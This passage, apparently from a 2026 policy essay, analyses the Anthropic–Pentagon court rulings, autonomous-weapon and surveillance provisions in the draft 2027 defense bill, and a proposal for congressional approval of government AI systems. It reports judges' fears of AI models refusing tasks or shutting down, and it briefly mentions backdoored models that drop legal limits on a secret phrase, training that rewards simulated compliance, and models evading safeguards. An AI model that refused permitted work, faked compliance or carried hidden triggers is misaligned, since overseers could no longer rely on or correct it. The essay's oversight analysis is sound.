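- **Statutory authority.** The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order to contractors. The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin held that a supplier openly insisting on contract terms is doing neither.

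Hegseth also skipped safeguards that Congress had written into the 2010 law. The law required him to tell certain congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but the six identical letters he sent left this out. The government called the mistake harmless. Lin disagreed, saying that Congress's failure to ask for more did not show what it would have done if properly briefed. Anyone who compared the letters with the statute could see the omission, but it took a lawsuit by the company to establish that Hegseth had broken the rule.

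Anthropic argued from the steel seizure case that neither Congress nor the Constitution gave Trump the authority to ban a supplier across the whole government. Lin rejected the argument because the company had cited too little law to prove it. Her judgment stops agencies from carrying out Trump's ban because it was retaliatory, but leaves open whether a president could issue a similar ban for a reason other than retaliation.

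In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, a commentary for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) criticizes both the flimsy security allegations and the officials' hostile social media posts. Those posts were also some of Anthropic's best evidence. Anthropic would have had a much harder time winning if the secretary had said nothing in public and spent six weeks on the paperwork.

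### The D.C. Circuit defers

The three judges in Washington gave considerable weight to military judgment early in the case. In April they declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while the case continued. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), in The Volokh Conspiracy, excerpts their order. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a page in Clearinghouse's litigation database, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

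On September 25, the appeals court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic in No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk the act covers. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also argued over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation already under way.

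The majority feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). They wrote that the president and the secretary should decide whether this danger outweighs that of using AI without Anthropic's limits. They rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. They also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion.

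The fear that Claude might refuse tasks is a better argument than the backdoor theory that failed in California, because a model can refuse a task as a result of its training, without anyone at the company intervening. But the refusals Lin examined had happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix them. Those incidents would not persuade many engineers that the military version was about to fail in combat, but they were enough for judges who were asking only whether the secretary's prediction was reasonable.

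Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the act's definition of a supply chain risk. At the oral argument in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. At the same hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Deeks and others worry that AI's opacity will keep overseers from checking the executive, and in this case it gave two judges a reason to let the executive decide.

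Their decision could also discourage companies from building law-following AI. If restrictions inside a model can help make its maker a supply chain risk, a company could lose business by training its model to refuse unlawful orders. A future secretary could say that the model might misjudge the law and refuse a lawful order in battle, which is true of any such model. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded.

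### How both rulings can stand

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2010 law | The designation under the 2018 act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | None before the penalty | Fair and prompt |
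| Result | Anthropic won most claims | Anthropic lost, 2-1 |

The two courts reviewed different orders under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) stressed in its brief to the D.C. Circuit. The 2018 act is worded more broadly, since it does not require an adversary and covers people who "manipulate" a product as well as those who sabotage it. The measures also differed in scope, and excluding one supplier from Pentagon systems is far easier to defend than ordering every agency and contractor to shun it. Both rulings can therefore take effect. Lin's judgment lets civilian agencies use Claude and lets defense contractors deal with Anthropic on unrelated work, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems, including the parts that contractors build.

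The statutes do not fully explain why the courts differed. Both considered the same weeks in February and March but disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Lin's account fits the evidence better, because an official who only wanted a different contract term did not need to bar contractors from buying Claude for their own offices. The D.C. Circuit did not have to defend that order, so the government's motives looked more ordinary.

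On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, although Congress's own records point to other kinds of threat.

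The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear it. Morse counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed a panel that had sided with the executive. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

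### What no court has decided

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would protect a company's right to refuse certain uses of its AI, but it wouldn't protect anyone from those uses. The Pentagon may still stop buying Claude and choose a supplier that accepts any lawful use, as Lin said repeatedly. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. Techdirt quotes a partial transcript, first reported by CNBC, in which Sam Altman tells OpenAI employees who might object to particular military strikes, "You don't get to weigh in on that."

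Neither court ruled on whether those uses are legal, because no one had asked them to. Anthropic could sue over lost contracts and a damaged reputation, but a person secretly watched by an AI system would first have to prove standing, which secrecy usually makes impossible. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held that political activists could not sue over the army's surveillance of civilians, because they could show only that knowing about it discouraged them from speaking. The Court was just as strict about standing in *Clapper*, the 2013 wiretapping case.

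People have found a few ways around this barrier. The American Civil Liberties Union could challenge the bulk collection of phone records because Edward Snowden's leak showed that the program covered its phone company. A criminal defendant can contest secret surveillance if prosecutors disclose that they are using evidence from it. This doesn't help people whom the government watches but never charges, and they would be most of the people in a program that monitored political opponents. Even a plaintiff with evidence can lose if the government persuades a court that the case would expose state secrets. Wikimedia's challenge to the interception of internet traffic failed for this reason in 2021.

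Autonomous weapons are even harder to challenge in court. In 2010 a federal court dismissed a suit by the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen whom the government reportedly planned to kill. The judge held that the father lacked standing and that the Constitution leaves such targeting decisions to the elected branches. Most people at risk from an American autonomous weapon would be foreigners abroad, whose claims would be weaker than an American citizen's.

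AI makes the standing problem worse because there will be fewer employees who could leak. In a brief supporting Anthropic, filed by Gibson Dunn (2026), 149 former judges argued that ordinary judicial review has no "national security" exception. That principle helps people who can get into court, who are likely to be suppliers much more often than targets.

### Who should draw the limits

Anthropic holds that a developer should be able to set some limits by contract. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but he argues that the company knows how its model fails and should not sell it for work the model can't do safely. A contract also takes effect at once, without a majority in Congress. One objection is that nobody elected Amodei. The Pentagon also had a practical complaint. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the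 company in real time for an exception to a limit, and no commander would want to do that during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any wider role in operations. The larger weakness for anyone worried about entrenchment is that Anthropic can't see violations and the government can replace it.

Hegseth argues that the executive should decide how the military uses AI, within existing law. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends this position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He grants that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces depend on. The objection has force because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. However, it assumes that someone outside the executive can check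 the executive's reading of the law. The phone-records program showed that officials can rely for years on a reading that a court later rejects. A president seeking to entrench their own power would have good reason to choose lawyers who read the law permissively.

Congress could settle the question by statute, and the dispute has already prompted several bills. A law would bind every supplier and agency, and would remain in force after the contract ended and the secretary left office. It would also address the complaint about unelected executives. If Congress banned a use, a president who went ahead with it would be at the "lowest ebb" of his power under Justice Jackson's framework. But "mass surveillance" is hard to define, rules for weapons can become outdated, and the president can veto a bill.

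The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives Congress another reason to act, because the majority was interpreting a statute that Congress can rewrite. Congress could specify that refusing a contract term does not by itself make an American company a supply chain risk, while still letting the Pentagon buy elsewhere. It cannot grant everyone standing, because the Supreme Court requires a concrete injury even when a statute creates a right to sue, but it could help people discover their injuries. Federal law already requires judges to notify the targets of ordinary criminal wiretaps, normally within 90 days after the wiretap ends. Congress could require similar delayed notice when an agency uses AI to single out an American for surveillance.

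## Military AI rules in the 2027 defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027 would limit the military's use of AI for lethal force and domestic monitoring. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) tied these limits to the Anthropic dispute, in which neither court decided which military uses of AI should be illegal.

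### A bill that Congress passes every year

Most AI bills never reach a vote, but Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than six decades. The act authorizes military pay, weapons and bases, so few members want to be blamed for its failure. The 2021 act was the only bill Congress passed over President Trump's veto in his first term. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers the NDAA one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy. The 2026 act required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee of senior officials on advanced AI and to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses. The 2027 draft goes further and would forbid some uses of AI.

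The main existing rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. The department can rescind the directive itself, whereas a statute would bind every future secretary of defense until Congress repealed it. Since December 2023 the law has required the secretary to tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, so they could learn of a rescission as late as a month after it happened.

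### What the Senate committee approved

Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9. Section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) contains the main rules on autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the section largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft.

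| Rule | What it would require | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force | The under secretary for research and engineering, or another official the secretary chooses, reviews each weapon before prototyping and before fielding |
| Intervention and shutdown | Operators can take over a weapon or stop it | The same official reviews the design, and the weapons-testing office checks that trained operators can switch it off |
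| Targeting records | The system keeps its target data, its decision logic and its operators' actions | The secretary of defense |
| Testing | The weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts | The director of operational test and evaluation, who heads the testing office |
| Incident repository | Units report malfunctions, near misses and wrongly selected targets | The secretary, who writes the reporting procedures |
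| Nuclear weapons | AI may not decide to launch or detonate one | The secretary, who is also the person the ban binds |

All these enforcers work for the president. Congress would receive one report each January until 2037 on "the administration of this section". The text sets no further requirements for the report's contents, so the Pentagon could comply without disclosing any incidents or targeting records. Committees could request those records, but they would need to know what to ask about.

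The rule on human judgment is weaker than it sounds. Critics of Directive 3000.09 have long complained that it never clearly defines "appropriate levels" of judgment. The committee text supplies two levels, but they rank weapons by the risk to human life if the weapon fails. That risk is little or none at Level 1 and moderate to high at Level 2. Neither level specifies how much a commander must know, or how long a commander must think, before approving an attack.

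Supervision and shutdown are also qualified requirements, which the Pentagon must meet only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". If a contractor designed a weapon that flies too far or too fast for anyone to supervise, the department could cite that design as the reason supervision wasn't appropriate. Another clause requires operators to have some means of deactivating a weapon that behaves illegally or unexpectedly. It has no such qualification, so it would be the better one to rely on.

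The reviewing official, the under secretary for research and engineering, has a conflict of interest because the same official is responsible for getting new technology into the armed forces. Emil Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, held the post in early 2026. An approval would last three years and also cover any "substantially similar variant", so the software in an approved weapon could change several times before anyone had to review it again.

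The nuclear ban is the clearest of the rules, but it covers only the decision to launch or detonate. AI could still analyze warnings of an incoming attack, choose targets, and recommend a strike to the president. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on June 2 that would also ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but the committee left that ban out of the defense bill.

The requirement that weapons operate consistently with American and international law, as far as practicable, is one of the less noticed, but it could turn out to be the most useful against entrenchment. A future defense secretary could read it as requiring law-following AI. But the text doesn't mention refusing orders, and almost everything else in the section is about making weapons do what their commanders intend. The locks put on nuclear weapons in the 1960s had the same limitation.

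### Stronger rules in the rival bills

Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam proposed tougher enforcement. Kelly's version, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would bar the Pentagon from fielding a weapon that can choose and attack targets without human supervision unless the testing director certified it. Testers would first have to try to jam, deceive and manipulate the weapon, and test it again after any significant software update. The committee borrowed heavily from this bill but had the under secretary approve weapons instead of the testing director.

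The committee also copied Kelly's incident repository provision almost word for word, but left out the last paragraph, which would have given the defense committees a classified briefing at least twice a year on the trends and risks that the incidents revealed. Without it, Congress would have no guaranteed way to learn about the Pentagon's failures, even though the Pentagon would have a better record of them. Restoring it would probably improve oversight more than any other small change to the section.

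Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would make a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks. Twice a year, the secretary would have to send Congress after-action reports on significant uses of AI and a list of fielded systems that the department could not certify as compliant. These reports would go to the judiciary and intelligence committees as well as the armed services committees, so more members with an interest in civil liberties would see them. The bill would also let personnel report confidentially that an AI system was harming civil liberties. The committee text protects operators who report an unreliable weapon or a bad interface, but doesn't mention reports that someone is using a reliable weapon illegally.

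The bills differ most on domestic surveillance. The committee text bans the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States only where the Constitution already forbids it, and exempts anything done "in accordance with applicable provisions of law". This does little about the AI profiling of purchased data that worried Anthropic. The ban applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", which helps if a court finds such profiling unconstitutional, but the Pentagon could continue until then.

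Schiff's proposal would bar the Pentagon from using AI to track people solely because they exercised rights such as free speech and assembly, or to infer their political identity. The Pentagon would generally need a warrant or other individual court order to track someone's location, and it could not buy Americans' personal data from brokers. Any other agency that received the Pentagon's data or analysis would have to follow the same rules, so officials could not avoid them by passing the work to the Department of Homeland Security.

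The Arms Control Association finds that the committee text and the Coons-Reed bill it draws on are less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals, such as Elissa Slotkin's. Kelly's bill is an exception because it deals with weapons and has no surveillance clause.

### An order to use autonomous systems against protesters

Suppose a president faces large protests after a disputed election and orders the armed forces to send autonomous systems into the crowd. The table compares how the committee's rules and Schiff's bill would treat three versions of this order. Other laws would also apply, including the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of federal troops as police.

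| Order | Committee text | Schiff's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Camera drones follow the crowd while software identifies people | Arguably not covered | Bans tracking people solely for protesting, but exempts unarmed platforms |
| Drones choose people and fire tear gas at them | Not covered if neither the drones nor their targeting software is lethal | Forbidden if it violates protesters' rights, and a named commander must control the force |
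| Drones choose people and shoot them | Forbidden without appropriate human judgment, or if the targeting is unconstitutional | Forbidden if it violates the Constitution or other federal law |

The committee's rules are weakest for the camera drones because a clause near the end of section 1647 limits "the requirements of this section" to lethal autonomous weapons and AI that supports lethal targeting. Read literally, the section's ban on monitoring people in the United States would apply only to those systems. The protesters' lawyers could answer that a ban is not a "requirement", and that Congress is unlikely to have written a surveillance ban that misses nearly all surveillance. Courts do try to avoid readings that leave a clause without effect, but the protesters would first need standing to make the argument.

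Schiff's bill has a similar flaw. It exempts unarmed platforms, and autonomous systems that aren't weapons, from several sections, including the one that protects civil liberties. A drone that only films a march would be exempt. Ordinary database software might still be covered if a human analyst ran each search, since it would not be acting autonomously. Officials could also claim they were tracking people for breaking a curfew, and therefore not "solely" for protesting.

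If the drones were lethal, the committee text would at least require the system to keep its targeting data and log its operators' actions, which an investigator could use to find out who approved each shot. But these records would stay inside the Pentagon. The incident repository would probably contain nothing about the attack, because it collects malfunctions and departures from a commander's intent or the rules of engagement, and a drone that attacked the people its commander wanted would have worked correctly. Schiff's bill would do better, because it would require the secretary to report a significant operation like this to Congress, though possibly six months later.

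Section 1647 has no formal presidential waiver, but it gives the government's lawyers several ways to defend such an order:

- **Human approval.** If a commander approved the list of targets in advance, the administration could argue that this met the requirement for human judgment. The section doesn't define how much judgment is enough.
- **Another statute.** The bans apply "except as may be provided in another statute". Lawyers could point to the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops at home in some emergencies.
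- **A crisis.** The section must not be read to prevent the "lawful use of military capabilities", or the rapid deployment of AI in a national security crisis. Nobody has to declare the crisis or tell Congress about it.
- **Another agency.** The bans bind the secretary of defense, so they would not stop federal police from flying the same drones.

None of these arguments would make it legal to shoot peaceful protesters, but officers could rely on a legal memo based on them during the first few days, before any court had ruled. Congress could remove most of the doubt by stating that the surveillance ban covers all military AI, armed or not. It could also require the Pentagon to notify the armed services and judiciary committees within 48 hours whenever it uses an autonomous system on people in the United States. This wouldn't slow operations abroad, where nearly all the military arguments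 for speed apply.

### Fast adoption and a shrinking testing office

Defense officials argue that the armed forces need AI to make decisions faster than rival militaries can (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with four frontier AI companies. It then planned to give a generative AI tool to millions of service members, civilian staff and contractors. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use".

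Much of the committee agrees with the Pentagon about adopting AI quickly. Section 1647 begins by making it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI to the extent practicable, with appropriate human oversight. The draft would also create a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, which would train forces and develop doctrine. Putting one headquarters in charge might end duplication between the services, but it would also make Forethought's advice to divide command of military AI more urgent.

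Supporters of fast adoption have a good case in some kinds of combat. A ship under attack from dozens of missiles cannot wait for an officer to approve each shot, and a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed cannot ask for instructions. The committee text already addresses the first problem by exempting supervised weapons that intercept such attacks. Most of its other rules apply while the Pentagon is designing, testing and approving a weapon, so they would add months to development but almost no delay in battle. Those months could still matter in a war like Ukraine's, where both sides change their drones every few weeks and it would be hard to review each new type before using it.

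*The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, warns that the Pentagon is spending tens of billions of dollars on new technology very quickly, and that military AI without safeguards could endanger civil liberties and lives. Fast buying makes independent testing more important, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds.

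Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the people who developed weapons to judge them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half, saying that some of its work was redundant. Section 1647 would make this smaller office responsible for testing every autonomous weapon the section covers, including those it would not normally oversee. The director could delegate the work, most likely to the services that want the weapons. Kelly's certification rule would put more pressure on the office, since a long queue would give the Pentagon a reason to ask Congress for an exemption. Congress would have to pay for more testers for either version to work.

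### A bill on the companies that supply frontier models

In October, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed rules for the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers. Their bill would cover companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million, according to Vincent. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who can reach their model weights and training systems, and whether their models had evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. Every 90 days, they would have to confirm that this information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours after discovering a serious incident, such as the theft of a model, to report it, and seven days to report a significant flaw or worrying behavior.

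The committee's NDAA draft already has a similar provision, section 1634, which would require the secretary to pass such reports to both armed services committees within seven days. Congress would get them much sooner than any information about autonomous weapons. The provision would also help with the double black box, because the information would come from the supplier. A company that found signs of a hidden loyalty in its model would have to report them, and members of Congress from both parties would learn of them.

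But the reports would cover risks that come from the supplier. If officials used a perfectly secure model to profile the president's critics, the company that supplied it would have nothing to report and might not even know. The reporting requirement could also pose a risk for law-following AI. If the Pentagon's regulations counted an unexpected refusal as worrying behavior, a company whose model refused an unlawful order would have to report that refusal to the department that gave the order.

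Two other parts of the draft would make the Pentagon less dependent on one supplier. Section 1637 would require competition for AI contracts and generally favor systems that work with several companies' products. Section 1646 would require the Pentagon's AI office to explain to Congress, within 30 days, why it had added a model to its plans for the department's generative AI platform or removed one. If officials dropped a company for refusing their terms, Congress would at least have their stated reason in writing.

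### The House version and the final bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the bill on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found the House version friendlier to industry and the Senate version more rigid, with more reporting requirements, though both tried to check the Pentagon's power over policy. A House Armed Services subcommittee proposed regional test centers and a national list of test facilities that the armed forces could use. These proposals would make AI weapons easier to test but would not set the tests a weapon had to pass.

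The full House had passed its bill by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared it with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits on military AI. Congress had not finished the bill as of early December. In most recent years, leaders of the two armed services committees have settled the differences between the two versions in private and sent both houses a single text. If they do so again, they could keep, weaken or drop section 1647, and other members would have to accept or reject the whole act.

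Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 dies, and the new Democratic majorities would have to start again. If they then wrote stricter rules, Trump could veto those too, and an override would need many Republican votes. Republicans on the committee have already accepted section 1647, so Democrats could take that weaker version now and use the 2028 act to restore Kelly's briefings and extend the surveillance ban to unarmed systems.

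## The proposal to require congressional approval before deployment

The Senate committee's defense bill would set rules for military AI in advance and leave the Pentagon to judge whether each system follows them. In May 2026 O'Keefe, who directs research at LawAI, proposed instead that the executive should need Congress to pass a law approving an AI system before deploying it for the government uses most open to abuse.

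### From a general ban to one approved system

The process would have six steps:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", the areas of government where it wants to approve AI systems individually. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. Many agencies would be unaffected.
2. The same statute bans AI in those areas unless a later law allows it.
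3. It exempts lower-risk classes of AI, such as narrow systems built for a single task, and it exempts development and testing.
4. Agencies build and test prototypes. Congress funds this work generously, partly to attract suppliers who might otherwise worry that it would reject the result. Officials brief the relevant committees and ask which tests they want.
5. The president submits a detailed application to deploy one system.
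6. The two branches negotiate, and Congress votes on the proposal, with any changes it has made, as an ordinary bill. If the bill becomes law, that system is legal and every other one stays banned.

O'Keefe compares this to Senate confirmation, which covers only the most senior officials because senators would have no time for anything else if they had to examine every federal employee. O'Keefe argues that if a few AI systems could do nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head.

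The ban resembles the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which forbids using regular troops to enforce domestic law unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it. That act also shows how exceptions can weaken a ban. Congress has kept broad ones, above all the Insurrection Act, and presidents largely decide when they apply.

O'Keefe bases the penalties on the Antideficiency Act, which forbids federal employees to spend more than Congress has appropriated. Employees who willfully deployed a banned system would face civil and criminal penalties, as would suppliers who willfully helped them. Prosecutors appear never to have convicted anyone under that act, which weakens the threat. A president who ordered an illegal deployment would also control the Justice Department and could pardon everyone involved. Suppliers might still hesitate, because they could not be sure of a pardon and the next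 administration could prosecute them.

### Why a law-abiding AI could still be dangerous

O'Keefe continues to argue for law-following AI. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent that would break the law to serve its user an "AI henchman".

In one example, a prison inmate needs daily medicine to save his eyesight, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop it because the inmate was rude to a guard. The inmate can sue a human warden, but if an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue. The federal civil rights statute allows suits only against a "person", the state may be immune, and the staff who withheld the medicine believed the note was real. The best protection would be an AI warden that refused to forge the note.

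In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) consider a president who orders a commando unit to kill a political rival. Human commandos have a duty to refuse, but an AI unit would refuse only if its makers had designed it to. Current models can read statutes themselves. Earlier scholars doubted that such a design was possible because they assumed programmers would have to translate every statute into code. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if they pass a specified test of whether they follow the law.

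The Trump administration has adopted some of this language. A national security memorandum of June 5, 2026, quoted in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), directs agencies to ensure that their AI is "steerable" and "controllable" and complies with "applicable laws, government policies, and guidance". But a president can rescind the memorandum and sets many of the policies the AI must follow.

A test might also miss the systems that matter most. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns that training may reward an agent for simulating compliance. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan warn that a hidden backdoor could switch off the legal limits when a user enters a secret phrase. Someone must also decide what the law means, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask whether Congress could require law-following AI without intruding on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive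 branch. They think it could, but want the argument to be airtight before the current Supreme Court hears it.

O'Keefe wants more than law-following AI mainly because laws have gaps, and clever AI systems will be good at finding them. Even a system that follows the law perfectly can exploit a gap, because doing so is legal and its training to follow the law gives it no reason to stop. AI companies have met the same difficulty. The documents they use to shape their models contain some absolute prohibitions but rely on something like good character for everything else. Congress could not usefully define good character in a statute, but it could study how a particular system had behaved in tests, much as senators study a nominee's record. O'Keefe therefore wants Congress to judge individual systems as well as write general rules.

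### A system that looks for crimes

His main example is an AI system that combines information the government already holds or can lawfully get. It might draw on purchased data, intelligence, public camera footage and mortgage applications. The system looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants to learn more, and recommends whom to prosecute.

Such a system would probably find thousands of unnoticed crimes, far more than prosecutors could pursue. If it identified 10,000 people who had misstated something on a federal form, and prosecutors had time for only 200 of them, whoever chose the 200 would have a great deal of power. Most of those chosen could be critics of the president, even if all of them were guilty and every warrant was valid.

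A law-following AI should refuse a direct order to pick the president's critics for prosecution, since that would violate the Constitution. It might not refuse an order to start with employees of universities and nonprofit groups, because that order doesn't mention politics, though it could produce a similar list. The defendants would struggle to prove what had happened. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court held that people who allege selective prosecution must produce some evidence that prosecutors spared others in a similar position before a court will order the government to open its files.

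Under O'Keefe's plan, Congress would examine this system before it was used on anyone. The table applies his suggestions to the example, with invented details.

| Part of the application | What the president might submit | A condition Congress could attach |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The underlying model, its instructions and its safeguards | Security fixes are allowed, but new uses need a new law |
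| Data | The agencies, brokers and cameras that supply it | No purchased location data |
| Test results | Error rates, and whether it flags members of both parties equally often | Outside testers repeat the tests every six months |
| Users | The investigators and prosecutors who can run it | No access for White House staff |
| Purposes | The crimes it may look for | No search may begin with a person's name |
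| Reporting | Monthly totals of people flagged and charged | Automatic reports to committee members from both parties |
| Scale | The offices that will use it | One district in the first year, and the approval expires after two |

Congress could also specify that breaking any required safeguard would void the whole approval, which O'Keefe suggests for especially risky systems. This would be a severe penalty for a minor breach such as a late report, but it would give officials a strong reason to keep the system within its limits.

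People charged because of an unapproved or altered AI system could help enforce the ban. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts might set aside regulatory orders that come from lawless AI agents. Congress could extend this idea to prosecutions by letting judges dismiss cases that began with a banned system. A defendant facing prison has standing to object, but few would know to do so unless prosecutors had to disclose that they had used the system.

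### Why the default matters

Congress once had an easier way to stop the executive, called the legislative veto. This was a statutory clause that let one house, both houses or sometimes a single committee cancel an executive action without passing a new law. Hundreds of statutes contained such a clause by the early 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026).

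In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House could not overturn an immigration judge's decision by passing a resolution on its own. Jagdish Rai Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. The judge suspended his deportation because he was of good character and would suffer extreme hardship if he had to leave. The House resolution reversed the suspensions for Chadha and five other people, and it passed without a debate or a recorded vote. The Court ruled that because the resolution changed Chadha's legal rights, it needed the approval of both houses and had to go to the president for signature or veto. Two weeks later, the Court applied the same rule to resolutions that both houses passed but did not send to the president.

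As a result, Congress cannot permit the executive to use AI and let a committee switch it off later. To stop a system, Congress would have to pass a law, which the president would probably veto. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the president could keep the system with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators.

Because the ban would already be in force, the president would need Congress to act before deploying a system. A majority in either house could block deployment by voting no, and the leaders of either house could block it by never holding a vote. Under ordinary Senate rules, 41 senators could also block it by refusing to end debate. The president could not overcome these obstacles with a veto, because no bill would have passed.

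This arrangement seems to comply with *Chadha*, since each approval would be a law passed in the normal way. Lawyers have argued for years over a similar plan, the REINS Act, which has passed the House but never become law. It would stop major regulations from taking effect unless Congress approved them. Opponents call this a one-house veto in disguise, because either house could defeat a regulation by doing nothing. Supporters answer that Congress may withdraw an agency's power to make major rules and invite it to submit proposals instead. The Congressional Research Service thinks approval procedures raise fewer constitutional doubts when they apply to genuine proposals. O'Keefe's ban should therefore state that agencies have no authority to use AI in a protected area, so that an application can only be a proposal.

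### Getting a president to sign the ban

Congress would need the president's signature to enact the ban, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override a veto. A president who wanted to use AI against opponents would have a strong incentive to refuse to sign, so Congress would need something to offer in exchange or unusually favorable political conditions.

Congress has imposed a similar requirement before. In 2002 the public learned of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research program to find terrorists by searching records of people's purchases, travel and medical care. In February 2003 Senator Ron Wyden's office announced that a large spending bill would include his amendment prohibiting deployment of the program's technology without Congress's express consent, except in lawful foreign intelligence investigations of non-citizens. The Senate had adopted the amendment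 unanimously, and President George W. Bush signed the spending bill. A president is less likely to veto a ban if doing so would also block money for the rest of the government.

Presidents have also accepted limits in return for new powers. The Congressional Research Service traces the first legislative veto to 1932, when Herbert Hoover offered it to Congress in exchange for authority to reorganize the government. O'Keefe's generous budget for prototypes could be part of a similar bargain. A president near the end of a second term might also sign a ban that would mostly bind a successor, especially if the other party seemed likely to win the next election.

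Once enacted, the ban would be hard to remove, because repeal would require both houses and the president to agree. But Congress would have to put the ban in permanent law, since conditions in annual spending bills usually expire when the funding does.

### Other ways for Congress to keep a say

Congress could adopt weaker measures if it could not enact the ban. The table applies the options in the Congressional Research Service report to government AI.

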